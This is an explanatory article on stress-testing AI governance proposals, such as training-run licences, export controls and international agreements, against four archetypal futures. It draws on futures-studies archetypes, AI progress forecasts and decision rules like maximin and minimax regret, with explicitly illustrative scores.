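# Stress-testing AI governance proposals against structurally different futures

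## What does it mean to stress-test an AI governance proposal?

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, institutions and company rules that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence develops and affects society. An AI governance proposal is a recommendation that a government, company or international organisation require, forbid, build or pay for something. Stress-testing a proposal means asking how it would fare in several quite different futures, including ones its designers do not expect. Bank regulators do much the same when they check whether a bank would survive a deep recession that nobody is forecasting.

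Most proposals belong to one of five kinds.

- Rules for developers oblige the companies that build AI models to do certain things, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before they sell it.
- Export controls restrict the sale abroad of what a rival would need to build advanced AI, above all specialised computer chips.
- International agreements bind several states to the same limits, for example a shared pause in training stronger models.
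- Resilience measures leave the AI alone and strengthen whatever it might damage, from hospital computer networks to vaccine supplies.
- Economic measures deal with work and income: retraining, income support, taxes on the profits of automation.

Anyone who drafts an AI governance proposal has some course of events in mind, even if the draft never mentions it. Export controls on chips make most sense if advanced AI still needs many scarce chips. Retraining makes sense if there are still jobs to retrain for. A stress test is a way to find out, while the text can still change, whether a sensible measure may turn out useless or even harmful if events take another course. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook from the British government's science office (GO-Science), uses the term to mean testing options "against a set of scenarios, trends or future events". In practice, this often means comparing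 options and scenarios in a table, which practitioners call wind-tunnelling.

### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A forecast is a statement about what will happen or how likely an event is. A scenario is a coherent description of how the future could go, which people use to test plans, not to make predictions. An improbable scenario can therefore still be useful, as long as it is possible and differs enough from the other scenarios to test something new.

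GO-Science also contrasts how people build the two. Most forecasting models project past trends forward. The modeller can vary an assumption, such as economic growth, to get a high, a middle and a low result. All three rest on one fixed view of how the system operates, so they become less reliable over longer periods, as the system changes. High, middle and low forecasts of AI progress have the same weakness, because they differ only in how fast AI advances and share one view of how the world works.

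How much this matters depends on the kind of ignorance involved. An insurer does not know which houses will burn down next year but knows fairly well how many will. That is risk: people know the possible outcomes and can put numbers on them. If everyone agreed on the probabilities, a government could grade a proposal by its expected result,

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ,

where each p is the probability of one future and each r is how well the proposal does in it, and then pick the proposal with the highest total. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, or on how the system works. The sum then lacks agreed values for p. It may lack agreed values for r as well, because people who disagree about how the system works will also disagree about what a proposal would do inside it.

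### What informed people expected at the end of 2026

The most closely watched measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps) then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means, roughly, that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

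In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of a little under an hour, which had been doubling about every seven months. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's chart had shown a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, and the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. At that pace, a horizon of fifty minutes in March 2025 would reach about 27 hours by November 2026, compared with about six hours under the old seven-month trend. Both figures are calculated, not measured, but the gap between them is a reason for caution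 about extrapolating from the latest points.

The pace held up in one careful check. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for error in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

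It is harder to say what the horizon implies for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR's horizon with figures from inside two AI companies, at a success rate of 80%. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which depends on context and on other people, and that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The gap therefore does not show that METR measured badly. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

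A fast trend is fairly well established on tasks with checkable answers, but people disagree about where it leads. Two groups published very different views on 10 November 2026.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as a transformative technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast it changes society. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years, so the useful question becomes whether testing can change too. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Two of the three had made a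 related case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). That paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. They want policy to reform existing institutions and build a broad set of defences, with resilience at the centre.

The other group was the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They urged an industry-wide pause,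 followed by an international agreement.

Their main reason was a METR study of the AI company Anthropic, published five days earlier. By their account, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months before, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4%. METR was much less certain, writing in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's researchers shared its uncertainty about how to put the evidence together.

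Tom Davidson, who also models AI progress, took a position in between after reading the METR study. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that AI will soon do all the work of AI research, which Davidson now considers much more likely. The second is that progress will then feed on itself and accelerate until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Davidson has become only moderately more confident in this second claim and calls it "far from inevitable", partly because researchers, human or artificial, may run short of the computing power they need for experiments.

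The disagreement is about how the system works, as well as about dates. Kapoor and colleagues put the bottleneck in organisations, Davidson thinks it may lie in computing power, and Lifland and colleagues see little that would hold progress back short of a decision to slow down. Deep uncertainty means disagreement of this kind. Each group's advice also suits the future it expects. A pause is urgent if superhuman researchers are a year away, and resilience matters most if powerful models will be widely available whatever anyone does. A legislator who has to vote before the argument is settled would like to know how each measure would do if the other side turned out to be right.

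### Four futures

Nobody in that dispute expects progress to stop soon or is planning for a breakdown of trade or government, so a test that used only their views would miss both possibilities. The four futures that follow are archetypes, general types of future defined by the overall shape of change, and each could cover many specific scenarios. Others, including the British government, have written sets of futures for AI. This set adapts a classic list by the futurist Jim Dator.

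Continued scaling is the future in which AI keeps improving along its present trend and institutions keep functioning. In 2032, for example, a new generation of models might come out every few months, each able to take on longer projects than the last, and three people in an architect's office might supervise work that once needed thirty. Parliaments, courts and chip factories would still operate, and an official could make a decent guess about next year's models from last year's. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar future.

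In a capability plateau, the abilities of the best AI systems stop rising, or nearly stop, though their use may still spread. The best model of 2032 does little that the best model of 2028 could not, but it costs a hundredth as much and runs on an office computer. Small clinics and fraudsters are still working out how to use it. The present steep trend does not rule this out. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages, and METR points out that if a levelling-off curve is fitted only to those stages, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. METR had seen no sign of slowing, but it would also have seen none if the ceiling were still some way off.

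Societal collapse means that states, trade or supply chains break down severely and for a long time, whatever the cause. It might follow a war that closes the shipping lanes around Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, or a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. In this future, data centres stand idle because they lack power and spare parts, and the ministry that wrote the AI rules can no longer pay its inspectors. People who copied models beforehand still have them on their hard drives and can run them on power from a generator.

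Discontinuous transformation is the future in which change is so fast or deep that present institutions and trends are no longer a guide. Davidson's second claim comes true in this future. AI systems take over research at a leading company, each generation designs a better one within weeks, and whole industries reorganise around them within a year. By October, an AI law passed in March applies to a kind of company that no longer exists. Davidson's distinction helps separate this future from continued scaling, because AI could do all the work of AI research and still improve slowly enough for officials to keep up if computing power limited its progress.

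### One licence in four futures

Suppose a law requires a licence for very large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Anyone who wants to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, must first satisfy a regulator that the result will be safe. The verdicts here are illustrative and rest on judgement alone.

Under continued scaling, the licence works much as its drafters hoped if somebody keeps the threshold up to date, because the few companies with the strongest models all need one and the regulator has time to examine each application. On a capability plateau, it does less every year, since much of the harm comes from cheap copies of existing models and from new models trained with too little computation to reach the threshold. After a societal collapse, there are hardly any large training runs to license and perhaps no regulator,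 while the old models remain in use. In a discontinuous transformation, the licence could matter enormously if the regulator refused the decisive training run, but it could have almost no effect if the decisive gains came from better methods using modest amounts of computing, or from a country without the law.

Supporters and opponents of the licence could both accept all four sentences. They would disagree about which future to plan for, but they could see from the sentences what each side would lose by planning for the wrong one.

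A proposal is robust if it performs acceptably on its stated aims in each of the four futures, even if it is not the best choice in any of them. Suppose one measure would work very well under continued scaling but cause serious harm if progress plateaued, while another would work acceptably in all four futures. Only the second is robust, even though someone certain of continued scaling would be right to prefer the first.

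The result of the test depends on how the proposal's aims are stated. If the aim of the licence is that nobody trains a dangerous new model without an outside check, the licence meets it by accident in a collapse, because hardly anybody is training anything. If the aim is to protect people from dangerous AI, the licence fails because of the old models on those hard drives. Whoever runs the test has to write down both the aims and the minimum acceptable result before looking at the futures, since otherwise almost any proposal can pass.

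## What makes two futures different in kind?

The four futures adapt a list by Jim Dator, who directed the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies. The center's approach is known as the Manoa School, after the university's campus. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) recalls that he first believed good data and models would reveal the one true future. He then kept meeting confident statements about the future that contradicted one another, though each made sense to anyone who accepted its premises. So he began to study the images of the future that people already hold, collecting as many as he could from corporate plans, politicians' speeches, laws, the closing chapters of books, science fiction, opinion polls, and his students and audiences around the world.

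He eventually sorted them into four groups. Continued growth is the official view of modern governments. It assumes that the economy can and should keep growing, and that schools and public agencies exist to help it do so. Collapse assumes that society is fragile or is running into limits. The cause may be economic, environmental, moral or external, such as an invasion or a meteor. The result ranges from a less developed society to human extinction.

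In a Discipline future, some people think growth destroys places and values that matter more than wealth, and others think a finite planet cannot sustain it. Society therefore reorganises itself around fundamental values and concentrates on survival and fair shares. Dator's examples of such values include Christian charity, the Hawaiian idea of aloha, and juche, the state ideology of North Korea, so a disciplined society may be gentle or brutal. In a Transformation future, technology, especially robotics, AI and genetic engineering, changes life itself until people become "posthuman".

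The Manoa School uses the four futures in workshops that help a community or organisation decide what future it wants, usually 20 to 50 years ahead. Participants first discuss the group's past, its present problems and the trends that may affect it. The organisers then decorate four rooms as the four futures and send some participants into each, or hand each table a written description. Nobody sees the other three futures beforehand. The organisers tell participants to suspend disbelief and make the best of the world they are in: "Love it, because you can't leave it."

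In groups of up to ten, participants work out what most people would do in that world, which of today's problems would be gone and which new ones would exist. They judge how likely and how desirable that world is, then name five things to do now to bring about its good parts and five to prevent its bad ones. They design a future of their own only after hearing the other groups' answers. In August 2006, more than 500 people went through such rooms to launch the Hawaii 2050 Sustainability Project, spending 45 minutes in each of two futures. The main purpose of the process is to choose a preferred future, and one aim of the four rooms is to shake the assumption that the future will be an intensified version of the present.

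### Different settings or a different model

Dator distinguishes his four futures from sets that offer high, medium and low versions of the same variables. His four rest on different ideas about how the world works, what people can know about it and often what they ought to do. The AI time horizon can illustrate the difference. If h₀ is today's horizon and d is the time it takes to double, the horizon after a time t is

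h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d).

Changing d from seven months to four is a parametric variation. It greatly changes the result, but the model stays the same because the horizon still doubles every d months indefinitely.

A structural variation changes the model. On a capability plateau, the horizon approaches a ceiling K, and a better formula might be

h(t) = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d)).

In a discontinuous transformation, d is no longer constant, because each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. After a societal collapse, hardly anyone is training models, so the formula no longer applies. In a disciplined society, the horizon depends on what people decide to allow.

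Whether two futures differ in kind depends on the model people are actually using. As K becomes extremely large, the second formula turns into the first, so anyone who starts with the second can treat the plateau as one more number to vary. More generally, once somebody has thought of a structural difference, a modeller can usually add it as a parameter.

For a governance proposal, that model is the drafters' account of how the measure will work. Export controls on chips are supposed to slow a rival because advanced AI needs many chips that the rival cannot make. If progress is somewhat faster than expected, the controls may matter more, but they work in the same way. If a few old chips turn out to be enough, the controls fail, however strictly officials enforce them. So two futures differ in kind for a proposal if it would have to work in a different way in each, or could not work in one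 of them. A large enough change in a single number can also meet this test, as a doubling time of two weeks would for a parliament that needs a year to pass a law.

Dator's distinction also covers values, which neither formula includes. People in a disciplined society might regard slower AI progress as a success. They could agree with people in a growth-minded society about all of a proposal's effects and still disagree about whether it had worked.

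### Do four groups cover everything?

Dator reports that most images fell "very naturally" into one of the four groups and that he needed no fifth. He makes two exceptions. One is the "flat" image, in which past, present and future are essentially the same. He associates it with societies that hardly change. The other is the belief that the future is unknowable and in God's hands.

He bases this claim on his own long experience of sorting images. The essay contains no count of the images, no rule for doubtful cases and no comparison with anyone else's sorting. *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health* nevertheless presents the four groups as a finding from decades of cross-cultural research. Fergnani and Song (2020) object in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films* that the method is widely used but "has never been rigorously tested".

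*The six scenario archetypes framework* (2020) derives six types of future from 140 science fiction films using grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of starting with a list. Cherryflava's blog post *Science fiction can help us explore the future better* lists them as Growth & Decay, Threats & New Hopes, Wasteworlds, The Powers That Be, Disarray and Inversion. Films are an odd sample, though, because a story needs conflict and few directors set one in a well-run society.

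Boschetti, Price and Walker (2016), in *Myths of the future and scenario archetypes*, surveyed 950 Australians online and identified five views of the future: social crisis, eco-crisis, techno-optimism, power and economic inequality, and social transformation. Among Dator's four futures, both crises resemble collapse, and techno-optimism could fit growth or transformation, but power and economic inequality has no obvious place.

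Research on cities and sustainability provides the best evidence that scenarios converge on a few types. In *Scenario Archetypes*, Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012) found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and sorted more than 160 of them into categories from the Global Scenario Group. This international team proposed three types of world in 1997 and later divided each into two. In the conventional worlds, either markets or strong environmental policies shape development. In the "great transitions", new values take hold, with either a new global approach to sustainability or small self-sufficient communities. "Barbarization" leads either to general breakdown or to a "fortress world", in which elites protect themselves from an impoverished majority. Hunt and colleagues considered four of the six distinct enough for practical use.

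This shows that many later scenarios fit the 1997 scheme, but they might have fit a different scheme equally well. The scenarios were also not independent, since some of their writers had built directly on the Global Scenario Group's work. Some scenarios appear under more than one heading, and only three appear under breakdown. Writers may rarely imagine breakdown because it is unlikely, but Dator offers another explanation, that for most of his career clients did not want to think about it.

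Quantitative text analysis has not settled how many kinds of future there are either. Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, used it to gather material from documents about the future, with the future of work as their case. Their method is a variation on Dator's, which starts from four predetermined futures. They offer it mainly as a faster way to collect material for scenarios, and do not present it as a test of whether four is the right number.

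Three of these studies include a type of future that doesn't fit well into Dator's groups, one defined by who holds power. The examples are the fortress world, the Australians' view about inequality and, judging by the name, The Powers That Be. Dator sorts futures by the overall direction of change, so a world of extreme inequality could fit into almost any of his groups. He wrote five futures for a class on space exploration, two of them versions of continued growth. In one, the United States dominates the world. In the other, global corporations rule and a huge underclass has little or no work. In his collapse future, the rich live in walled cities.

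Dator accepts a fifth future as long as each of the four groups has at least one example. For AI, a second example from the same group can be useful. A national licence for large training runs relies on the government being stronger than the companies it licenses, which is true in the first growth future and doubtful in the second, yet both would count as continued scaling if AI kept to its trend. Four groups are a reasonable way to get varied futures, but nobody has shown that four is the correct number, and a tester who writes only one example of each can miss differences that decide whether a proposal works.

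### Is collapse the worst case, and are all four equally likely?

Dator insists that collapse is not a "worst case". He argues that many people would welcome a simpler life and that every disaster has winners as well as losers. His workshops are meant to demonstrate this, because groups usually find a way to live in whatever future they are assigned. However, participants are told to respond positively and not to dwell on the negative side, so their success is weak evidence about collapse. The claim about winners also fails for human extinction, which his definition of collapse includes.

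The claim is more convincing as advice about stress-testing. If officials label one future the worst case, they may skip it as too remote, or assume that a measure that works there will work in any future. The label doesn't justify either response. A stockpile of generators and paper records could be very useful after a collapse but almost irrelevant in a discontinuous transformation, which might be worse for humanity.

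He also writes that in the long run all four futures "have equal probabilities of happening", but gives no data for this. The claim is hard to reconcile with his view that accurate prediction is impossible, since someone who cannot estimate the probabilities cannot know that they are equal. His own workshop instructions ask participants to judge how probable their future is.

The nearest thing to a test comes from the University of Houston's foresight programme. Hines, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons*, collected more than 100 published or private sets of scenarios about particular fields, such as hotels, credit unions and South African politics. They kept the 78 sets whose scenarios fitted their version of the archetypes. Their version replaces discipline with new equilibrium, in which a challenged system makes compromises to survive,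 as when governments bailed out the banks in the Great Recession. They then judged what had happened to each field since, though only 25 sets had reached the date they were written for.

| Where the field had got to | All 78 sets | The 25 that reached their date |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the baseline | 26 (33%) | 3 (12%) |
| Collapse | 22 (28%) | 7 (28%) |
| New equilibrium | 21 (27%) | 9 (36%) |
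| Between collapse and new equilibrium | 2 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| Transformation | 7 (9%) | 5 (20%) |

Outcomes across all 78 sets are clearly uneven, but many sets had years left to run, and the team expected transformation to come last. The 25 finished sets are less decisive, because if the four outcomes were equally likely, 25 cases would still come out at least this uneven about one time in four. These sets also covered only 10 to 16 years, too short to show the long run, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. Their idea of collapse is mild enough to include a recession, so the 28% is not the chance that a civilisation breaks down.

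Of the seven fields that reached transformation, five went through a new equilibrium, one through a mixture of new equilibrium and collapse, and one got there directly. None went through collapse alone, which is some evidence against the idea that collapse clears the way for something better, though seven cases are too few to establish a rule.

If every group of futures gets an equal probability, the probability of a particular future also depends on how the groups are drawn. Dator treats discipline as its own group, so it would get a probability of a quarter. Hines and colleagues regard it as one form of transformation, driven by values instead of technology, so it would have to share a quarter with technological transformation.

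Nick Bostrom (2009) observes in *The Future of Humanity* that the cumulative probability of extinction can only rise with time, because extinction is permanent. If the risk were a constant 1% per century, the chance that humanity had died out after n centuries would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% after 10,000 years. Unless the risk falls towards zero, the four futures cannot stay equally likely indefinitely.

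Dator concludes that all four futures "need to be considered in equal measure and sincerity", and this practical advice holds despite these objections. Workshop participants left to themselves will spend their time on the future they expect, so giving each future equal time is a sensible rule. That rule does not justify giving the futures equal weights in a calculation, where the weights can decide which proposal wins.

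### Other ways to divide the future

Bostrom's own scheme covers thousands of years or more and divides humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction; recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers; plateau, in which the human condition stays near its present level or rises somewhat and then levels off; and posthumanity, in which it changes beyond recognition, for example because people live for more than 500 years. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), by Seth Baum, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, also describes four: civilisation may stay much as it is, suffer a catastrophe, go through a radical technological transformation or expand into space. Bostrom and Baum's group both doubt that the present state of affairs could last into the distant future.

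Clement Bezold, whom Dator mentored, adapted the four archetypes for clients who want to improve things. In a 2009 essay in the Journal of Futures Studies, Bezold describes "aspirational futures", which consist of a most likely scenario, a challenging one about what could go wrong, and one or two visionary ones with paths for reaching them. These types depend partly on what people expect and want, so a course of events that one group considers most likely could be visionary to another.

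The table matches these schemes with the four futures used to test AI proposals. The placements are judgements, and several are loose.

| Scheme | Continued scaling | Capability plateau | Societal collapse | Discontinuous transformation | No close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dator | Continued growth | none | Collapse | Transformation | Discipline |
| Bostrom | none | Plateau | Extinction; recurrent collapse | Posthumanity | none |
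| Baum and colleagues | none | Status quo | Catastrophe | Technological transformation | Expansion into space |
| Bezold | Most likely | none | Challenge | Visionary, in part | none |
| Hines and colleagues | Baseline | none | Collapse | Transformation | New equilibrium |
| Hunt and colleagues | Market forces; policy reform | none | Breakdown; fortress world | none | New sustainability paradigm; self-sufficient communities |

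Only the two schemes that cover very long periods include anything like a plateau, and in both the whole human condition levels off. A capability plateau concerns only AI, which could stop improving while medicine, energy and the wider economy kept advancing. Even if civilisation could not stand still for thousands of years, AI could still stall for fifteen, which is a long time for a legislator.

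The futures can also overlap. A war that destroyed the chip factories would cause a societal collapse and, as a by-product, stop AI from improving. Testers therefore have to classify futures by their causes as well as by how AI capabilities change over time.

### A ceiling and a decision

A graph of AI capabilities could look equally flat under discipline and under a capability plateau. Under a plateau, developers cannot go further however much they spend, whereas under discipline they could, but society has decided that they should not. Replacing discipline with a plateau therefore leaves the test without a future of deliberate restraint.

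Other adaptations have blurred this difference too. The United Nations Development Programme's scenario course teaches baseline, collapse, new equilibrium and transformation, without a separate category for discipline. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) keeps discipline but defines it by the shape of its path. Its thousand-year scenarios, written to help astronomers look for signs of alien technology, treat growth as an upward path, collapse as a downward one, discipline as a steady or horizontal one and transformation as a disjointed one. But a steady path can come from a choice, a technical limit or exhaustion. Two of the paper's three basic social scenarios also needed double labels, such as "discipline/collapse" for one in which a single ruler gains power while most people's lives get worse.

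The reason for the flat line is crucial for AI governance. On a true plateau, no company can achieve a breakthrough, so preventing one requires no inspectors or international agreement. Under discipline, the limit lasts only as long as people enforce it, and it may fail if one powerful state refuses to join. Enforcement may also become harder every year. Suppose better chips and methods halve the cost of training a forbidden model each year. After ten years it would cost about a thousandth as much, and many more companies, governments and criminals could afford to break the rule.

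Licensing large training runs would gradually lose its use if AI progress plateaued, but it could be the main means of restraint in a disciplined society. The threshold for needing a licence would then have to fall as training became more efficient. Officials would need to decide who could have an exception, perhaps for medical research or the armed forces, and the public would need some protection against a government that used the inspections to watch its critics.

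The omission is most serious for proposals meant to bring about restraint. *AI 2027*, for example, comes from forecasters who want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeeded, the result would be a disciplined future, at least for AI. A test limited to scaling, plateau, collapse and transformation could check whether a pause is possible, necessary or too late, but not how it would fare in its tenth year, when chips are cheaper, the original alarm has faded and some signatories want to leave.

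The plateau is still worth keeping because AI may reach a technical limit, a possibility Dator's list doesn't include. Testers can add discipline as a fifth future when a proposal depends on people continuing to refrain from something they could do.

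## How is a proposal scored against four futures?

Testers usually score proposals in a workshop. GO-Science recommends that up to 16 people spend about two hours marking policy options against a set of scenarios. They don't need to have written the scenarios, but they have to know them. Scoring an AI proposal takes more preparation than this.

### From a draft to a table

*Policy Stress-testing*, GO-Science's worksheet for facilitators, sets aside ten minutes to present the options and make sure everyone understands the policy and its objectives. For an AI proposal, the testers also need a list of all the assumptions it needs to work. A licence for large training runs depends on at least four: that dangerous models need a lot of computation, that the regulator can find out who is using it, that the law applies to those companies, and that somebody can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

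Each future then needs enough detail for people to check those assumptions. "AI progress stalls" is too vague, because it leaves open who owns the models and whether the regulator still has staff. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a good example of enough detail. It describes each of five scenarios under six headings: AI's abilities, who has access to it, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries. It gives each heading a score from 1 to 5 and an explanation. The scenarios deliberately leave out intervention by the British government. Otherwise, a scenario might already include the policy being tested, and nobody could tell what difference the policy made.

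Keeping only the futures that seem relevant limits what the test can show. Britain's health department adapted these scenarios for its own planning but used only three, all of which assume advanced AI. It reasoned that the important question for health care was how the country would use such AI, not whether it would exist. This made the exercise more focused, but the exercise could not show how a health policy would fare if AI progress slowed.

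The participants then split into groups, ideally one per scenario, and each group spends an hour judging every policy in its own scenario. They must not alter the scenario to help a policy. For example, a group that likes the licence might be inclined to decide that a few inspectors would keep working after a collapse. It helps to go through the list of assumptions and ask whether each one still holds and, if it doesn't, what the policy would then do.

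GO-Science's template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), lists options in rows and scenarios in columns, and each cell is marked robust, modify or will not work. The main handbook uses "redundant" instead of "will not work", but the terms mean different things. A licence is redundant, and does little harm, if nobody is training large models. If cheap models are causing the damage while the public believes the licence protects them, the licence does not work and may be worse than nothing. Testers should record which one they mean.

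The table below shows marks for the licence discussed earlier, with its row displayed as a column to leave room for possible changes. The marks are illustrative judgements and assume that the draft updates its threshold every year.

| Future | Mark | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | Robust | None |
| Capability plateau | Modify | Add duties for companies that offer AI to the public, even if their models fall below the threshold |
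| Societal collapse | Will not work | None; other measures have to cover this future |
| Discontinuous transformation | Modify | Let the regulator halt a training run within a day, since new models arrive faster than it can examine them |

GO-Science advises taking forward the options that work in every scenario and revising those that work in none. An option that works in only some can either be revised or become a contingency plan for the futures it suits. A revised proposal has to be tested against all four futures again, because a change that helps in one may do harm in another. The power to halt a training run within a day would help in a transformation, but under continued scaling an official could abuse it to delay a harmless project. GO-Science calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and says that a complex policy may need several rounds. It also warns facilitators about groupthink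 and about people who defend their favourite option.

### Four rules for reaching a verdict

Few proposals are robust in every future, so testers need a way to compare mixed results. Four common rules do this without estimating how likely each future is. At least in their general form, these rules require numerical scores instead of verbal marks. Let s(i, j) be the score of proposal i in future j, and let n be the number of futures.

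- **Average score.** A(i) = [s(i, 1) + … + s(i, n)] / n. The highest average wins. This is Laplace's rule, and it amounts to treating all the futures as equally likely.
- **Best worst case, or maximin.** W(i) = the smallest s(i, j) over all futures j. The highest W wins. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it.
- **Smallest maximum regret.** The regret r(i, j) is the best score that any proposal gets in future j, minus s(i, j). R(i) is the largest of proposal i's regrets, and the lowest R wins. This rule comes from Leonard Savage, another statistician.
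- **Number of futures that meet a minimum.** C(i) = the number of futures in which s(i, j) ≥ m, where m is the lowest acceptable score. The highest C wins. Specialists call this Starr's domain criterion.

TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, suggests maximin for people responsible for health, security or safety, and regret for elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision afterwards. It suggests the average for people who can list every possibility and are unlikely to be surprised. Few if any people working on AI are in that position.

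The rules also require different kinds of scores. An average makes sense only if the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9, and regret requires meaningful differences between scores too. Maximin needs only a ranking from bad to good that means the same in every future, and the count needs only a yes or no for each future. A table that contains only "robust", "modify" and "will not work" can therefore support maximin and the count, but not an average or regret.

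### A worked example

Suppose a government is comparing a licence for large training runs, a resilience programme for hospitals and power grids, and an international agreement that limits the most powerful AI. The scores out of 10 are invented to show how the arithmetic works and are not evidence about real measures.

| Proposal | Scaling | Plateau | Collapse | Transformation | Average | Worst case | Largest regret | Futures scoring 5 or more |
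|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for training runs | 9 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | 1 | **5** | 2 |
| Resilience programme | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4.75 | **3** | 6 | **3** |
| International agreement | 8 | 4 | 0 | 9 | **5.25** | 0 | 6 | 2 |

A proposal's regret in each column is the best score in that column minus the proposal's own score. The best scores are 9, 5, 6 and 9, so the licence's regrets are 0, 2, 5 and 3, and its largest is 5. The regrets are 4, 0, 0 and 6 for the resilience programme, and 1, 1, 6 and 0 for the agreement.

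The agreement has the best average, the resilience programme has the best worst case, and the licence has the smallest maximum regret. An honest analyst could recommend any of them. Counting the futures in which a proposal reaches a minimum score favours resilience if the minimum is 5 and the agreement if it is 7. Such disagreements don't require unusual numbers. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, applies the average, maximin (best worst case) and regret to one table of four options, and each rule has a different winner. The maximin winner comes last under the other two rules.

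If the testers drop the collapse future because it seems far-fetched, the averages become 6 for the licence, 4.33 for resilience and 7 for the agreement. The worst cases are 3, 3 and 4, and the largest regrets are 3, 6 and 1. The agreement now ranks best on all three measures, although no score has changed.

People who disagree about the chance of collapse can still use the table. If that chance is q and the other three futures are equally likely, the agreement's expected score is 7(1 − q) and the resilience programme's is 4.33(1 − q) + 6q. The agreement scores higher when q is below about 31%. Officials who disagree about the exact value of q might easily agree that it is below 31%.

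Revising a proposal can also help more than arguing about which rule to use. Suppose negotiators add a duty for every signatory to keep emergency equipment that works without AI or the internet. This raises the agreement's collapse score from 0 to 2, but the cost lowers its scaling score from 8 to 7. Its average rises to 5.5 and its largest regret falls to 4, so it now wins under both rules. Its worst case is 2, one point below the resilience programme's.

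### Why the rules disagree

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) explain why rules disagree by splitting each one into three steps. Analysts first decide what to do with each result: leave it alone, turn it into a regret, or record only whether it is good enough. They then decide which futures to use, perhaps all of them or only the worst. Finally, they combine the remaining results, for instance by taking a mean. Rules with similar steps tend to agree. Agreement also depends on the proposals being compared, because if one beats another in every future, none of the four rules will rank the better one lower.

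They tested this on three water systems. In southern Adelaide, they compared 72 plans for expanding the water supply across 125 scenarios, judging each plan by the share of years in which supply met demand. At Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 ways of controlling the water released from the lake across 28 climate scenarios, assessing flooding and irrigation separately. For the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, they compared 11 flood plans across 3,000 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of pairs of options that two rules put in the same order.

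| Rules compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and maximum regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Average and maximin | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximum regret and maximin | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |

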